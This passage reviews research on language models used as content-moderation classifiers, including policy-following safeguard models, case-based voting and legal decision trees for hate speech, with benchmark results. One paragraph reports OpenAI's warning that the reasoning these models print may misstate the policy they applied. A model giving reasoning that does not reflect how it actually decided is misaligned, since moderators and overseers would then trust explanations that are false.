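Some developers train models specifically to follow whatever policy they are given. *CoPE* (2025) describes one small model of this kind. OpenAI released two others, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025 for anyone to download. They return a decision and the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test in which each model received several policies at once and had to be right about all of them. The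 larger safeguard model managed this for 46.3% of the texts, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. This is a strict measure, because a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score only 47%.

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform these models. It also warns that the reasoning they print may misstate the policy, so a moderator can't take it as proof that the model followed the rules. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) checks this more directly in one test, which divides Facebook's hate speech policy into 41 labels. The model has to detect a violation and pick the rule that the post breaks. This would catch errors like GPT-4's in Luo and colleagues' study, where it cited the wrong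 offence.

OpenAI says it also uses this method in its own products, where small, fast classifiers select content on sensitive subjects such as self-harm and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. This kind of reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. OpenAI often starts with a strict policy for a new product and adjusts it later, which would be slow if each change required retraining. Most of this information concerns the output of OpenAI's own AI systems, so it doesn't show how a social network would handle users' posts, although the chat platform Discord helped test the safeguard models.

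*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies content by a vote among past decisions about similar content. A platform changes its policy by relabelling the stored cases instead of rewriting the rules. The method suits rules that people find easier to illustrate than to state. But users can't read a collection of cases the way they can read a rule, and a new kind of post may have no close precedent.

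### Does a better definition close the gap to experts?

The evidence doesn't show that simply putting a definition in the prompt makes a model apply it as a court would. In von Cossel's study, the long prompt defined every element in detail, but its precision was often no better than the bare question's. Berlin and Swanda's documents brought models closer to one another, but that doesn't show that the models would agree with a court.

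Having the model answer each legal question and a program combine the answers looks more promising. A legal expert labelled 102 of von Cossel's posts and judged nine punishable. With the tree, GPT-4o found eight of the nine and wrongly flagged five others, for a kappa of about 0.70. With the long prompt, it found all nine but wrongly flagged 22 others, for a kappa of about 0.36. The tree's kappa is not far below the 0.79 among Ludwig and colleagues' experts, who labelled different posts. But it depends on one expert's labels and only nine punishable posts, so changing a couple of labels would move it considerably.

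Rewording a policy can't make a model match labels that follow a different rule. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) adds a detailed "playbook", learned from labelled examples, to a short hate speech policy and tests the combination on HateXplain. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the average F1 was 68%. Because HateXplain's annotators often disagreed and worked from unpublished instructions, nobody can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the model.

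### Have newer models already closed it?

Models have improved so quickly that scores from 2024 are a poor guide to what current models can do. The tests based on legal definitions also differ in what they used as the correct answer.

| Study | Newest models tested | Source of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ludwig and colleagues | 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2, Phi-3, Command R+ | Three legal experts |
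| Ludwig and Altmann | 2025: Qwen 3 | Competition organisers |
| von Cossel | 2025: GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss-120b | Laypeople, plus one expert for 102 posts |
| Gnadt and colleagues | 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemma 4 | A six-question legal scheme |

The newest models did not do best in these tests. GPT-5 mini had the worst recall with von Cossel's tree, though it is a small model and von Cossel developed the tree using GPT-4o. When Gnadt and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 only the names of the offences, it scored 0.44, far below the program that copied the nearest label. With the six questions and some examples, it scored 0.716, slightly below the best result from the much smaller Gemma 4.

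Gnadt and colleagues' results are weak evidence about what GPT-5.5 can do, because they tested models with reasoning switched off, and reasoning ought to help a model work through a statute step by step. Berlin and Swanda's results suggest that leading models from early 2026 can follow long written rules more consistently than human annotators, but those rules were Cisco's own, not a criminal code. The claim that newer models match legal experts is therefore unproven. Testing it would require several experts, many more punishable posts and current models with reasoning switched on.

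Even a model that matched the experts would need a "cannot tell" option for posts whose text doesn't contain enough information to decide. Von Cossel's bare question allows only "punishable" or "not punishable". If a developer put the *Brandenburg* test and P3, the call to burn down the hostel, into a prompt, the correct answer would be "cannot tell", because incitement depends on facts outside the post.
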